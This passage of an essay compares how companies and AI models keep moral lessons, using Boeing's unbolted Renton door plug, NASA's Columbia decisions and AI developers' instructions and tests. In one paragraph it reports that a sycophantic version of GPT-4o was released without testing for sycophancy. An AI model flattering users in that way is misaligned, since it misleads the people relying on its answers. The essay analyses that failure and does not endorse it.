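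In September 2023, Boeing staff at the factory in Renton, Washington, noticed five faulty rivets beside the plug. Before a supplier's mechanics could replace them, someone had to open the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for reassembly and required an inspection. An entry in the factory's message log on the evening of 17 September stated the rule: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." The plug was open the next morning, but nobody had written a removal record. On the evening of 19 September, someone closed the plug without putting the bolts back. Investigators never established who opened it or who closed it.

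Because there was no removal record, the later checks missed the problem. The inspector who signed off the job on 20 September confirmed that each listed step had a signature but did not look at the aircraft. A photograph that Boeing staff texted the evening before shows the plug closed with bolts missing.

Several of Boeing's ways of retaining knowledge had failed. The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years and added alerts, workshops and training, but violations continued. The worker with the most experience of opening plugs was on leave. He had shown only one or two colleagues how to do it, and Boeing did not document this kind of on-the-job training.

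Few others had a chance to learn how to open or remove the plugs. The factory was producing at least 30 aircraft a month, but its records from 2022 until then showed that plugs had been opened or removed on only six. Boeing had also lost many experienced workers. A senior manager told the investigators that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25% and 30% in a decade.

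Records outside the company were incomplete too. The Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees Boeing, typically kept enforcement records for only five years, although problems with this instruction went back at least ten years. Its inspectors recorded 68 suspected violations at Renton in the year to September 2023, but did not refer to the instruction in any of them.

Keeping more rules would not have solved Boeing's problem. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, distinguishes accidental loss of knowledge from forgetting that an organisation needs in order to learn. Boeing probably needed to forget parts of its long instruction, since a worker has to find the rule among the exceptions before following it.

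In May 2025, Boeing was still trying to certify a redesign that would build the lesson into the aircraft. Two extra devices would hold the door plug even without the bolts, and workers could not fit the wall panels until they had engaged the devices. Cords would keep removed bolts hanging in view. The redesign would protect passengers even if workers forgot the rule, but only from loose door plugs. A filter on medical terms in Maria's emails would also guard against only one kind of mistake.

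### Companies and models compared

For a company, a newcomer is a new employee. For a model, it can be the next session or the model that replaces it.

| Learner | Where the lesson is stored | Who can revise it | Whether it binds newcomers | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | People, culture, procedures, roles, the workplace and outside archives | Managers and the staff who look after the policy | On paper, yes; in practice, if someone trains and checks them | Experienced staff leave, attention shifts or people stop following the rule |
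| Bare model | The weights, or the context for one session | The developer for the weights, the user for the context | New sessions share the weights but not the old context; a new model may have neither | The session ends, or training changes the weights |
| Model with memory | Notes, read by a model with its own weights | The user and the memory software | Later sessions that retrieve the note, though a new model may apply it differently | Someone deletes the note, the software distorts it or a search misses it |
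| Developer with its model | The company's own memory, plus instructions, tests, published principles and weights | The developer's staff | New staff and new models, if staff keep using the instructions and tests | Staff drop a test, leave an instruction out of a product or train the behaviour away |

### Written policies and actual conduct

The door plug case shows that companies don't always keep their lessons, which weakens any simple contrast between companies and models. Boeing had had a rule on removals for at least a decade, and all the door workers whom the NTSB interviewed had written removal records before. Its files contained records of 62 occasions since 2018 when staff had opened or removed a plug. Boeing therefore had something like a disposition to document removals, but it failed when one experienced worker was absent. A written policy is evidence that a company once learned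 a lesson, but finding out whether the company still has that lesson requires looking at how its staff behave.

A model with good instructions may do well by that standard. Its developer can supply them at the start of every session, whereas employees can miss training. The systems that Lyu and colleagues tested almost always followed a norm when it came just before the request. But that norm was short and had no exceptions, and a system prompt with 50 pages of exceptions might confuse a model too.

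Comparing a company with a model on its own is also unfair, because an employee with no training, colleagues or handbook would repeat old mistakes too. A developer together with its model is more like a company. For example, OpenAI's tests work like factory inspections, and its Codex instructions and Model Spec resemble the written policies in French's decision structure.

These arrangements can also fail as they do in companies. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but didn't test for it before releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, much as Boeing had a rule for work on the door plug but didn't inspect that work. The similarity makes it more plausible that a developer can keep a moral lesson, but doesn't settle whether the model itself has learned anything.

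Companies usually replace workers gradually, so experienced staff can train the newcomers, but an AI developer may replace a model for all its users at once. That is more like moving the Crater work to Houston when few of the old team would go. However, the developer can run every saved test on the new model before releasing it, while Boeing could hardly have each new employee practise opening hundreds of door plugs.

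### Members who understand, contest and enforce rules

A company has members who can understand a rule, argue against it and make other people follow it, which even a model with instructions and tests lacks. For example, Daniel might notice that one of Priya's tests penalises a model for mentioning Tom's illness in a letter about his sick pay. He can look up Maria's complaint, see that it was about things told in confidence, and correct the test for everyone who uses it later. A model may identify the same problem while writing the letter and handle it well, but the next session starts with the old rule unless someone saves the model's reasoning.

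Members also need to be able to object, because a rule can be mistaken or badly written. Boeing's employees reported problems with the removal instruction through its internal Speak Up system, but Boeing's revisions didn't solve them. At NASA, engineers who were worried about the foam asked for images of Columbia in orbit. Managers refused and expected the engineers to prove the shuttle was in danger, which they could hardly do without the images. Objections help a company keep a lesson only if someone with authority acts on them. A model can tell a user that an instruction seems wrong, but the user usually can't change the developer's rules, and the objection may never reach anyone who can.

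Boeing's staff did enforce one rule well. When a supplier's mechanic recorded that he had replaced the faulty rivets, Boeing's quality staff noted that he had "just painted over" them. Five days later, they again refused to accept the damaged rivets. They caught a fault that the supplier's paperwork listed as fixed, whereas the inspector who signed off the whole job on 20 September relied on the paperwork. A developer can give some of this checking to a model, for example by having it check another model's emails for information shared in confidence. But staff still choose the standard and decide what happens when an email fails the check.

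Courtenage gives another reason to think that a company's members matter. A machine's designers determine the beliefs and desires it acts on. Courtenage compares this to covertly manipulating a person, which normally excuses that person from responsibility. People design companies too, but a company acts through members who make free choices. The contrast is less sharp in practice, since companies also shape what their staff believe. Courtenage allows that a machine with a loose enough design might be free enough to be responsible.

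The freedom that lets a company's members repair bad rules can also make its memory less reliable. Managers can let a good rule lapse when money is short or a schedule is tight, as NASA's managers did. A model may ignore an instruction in one session, but it normally can't withdraw that instruction from other sessions.
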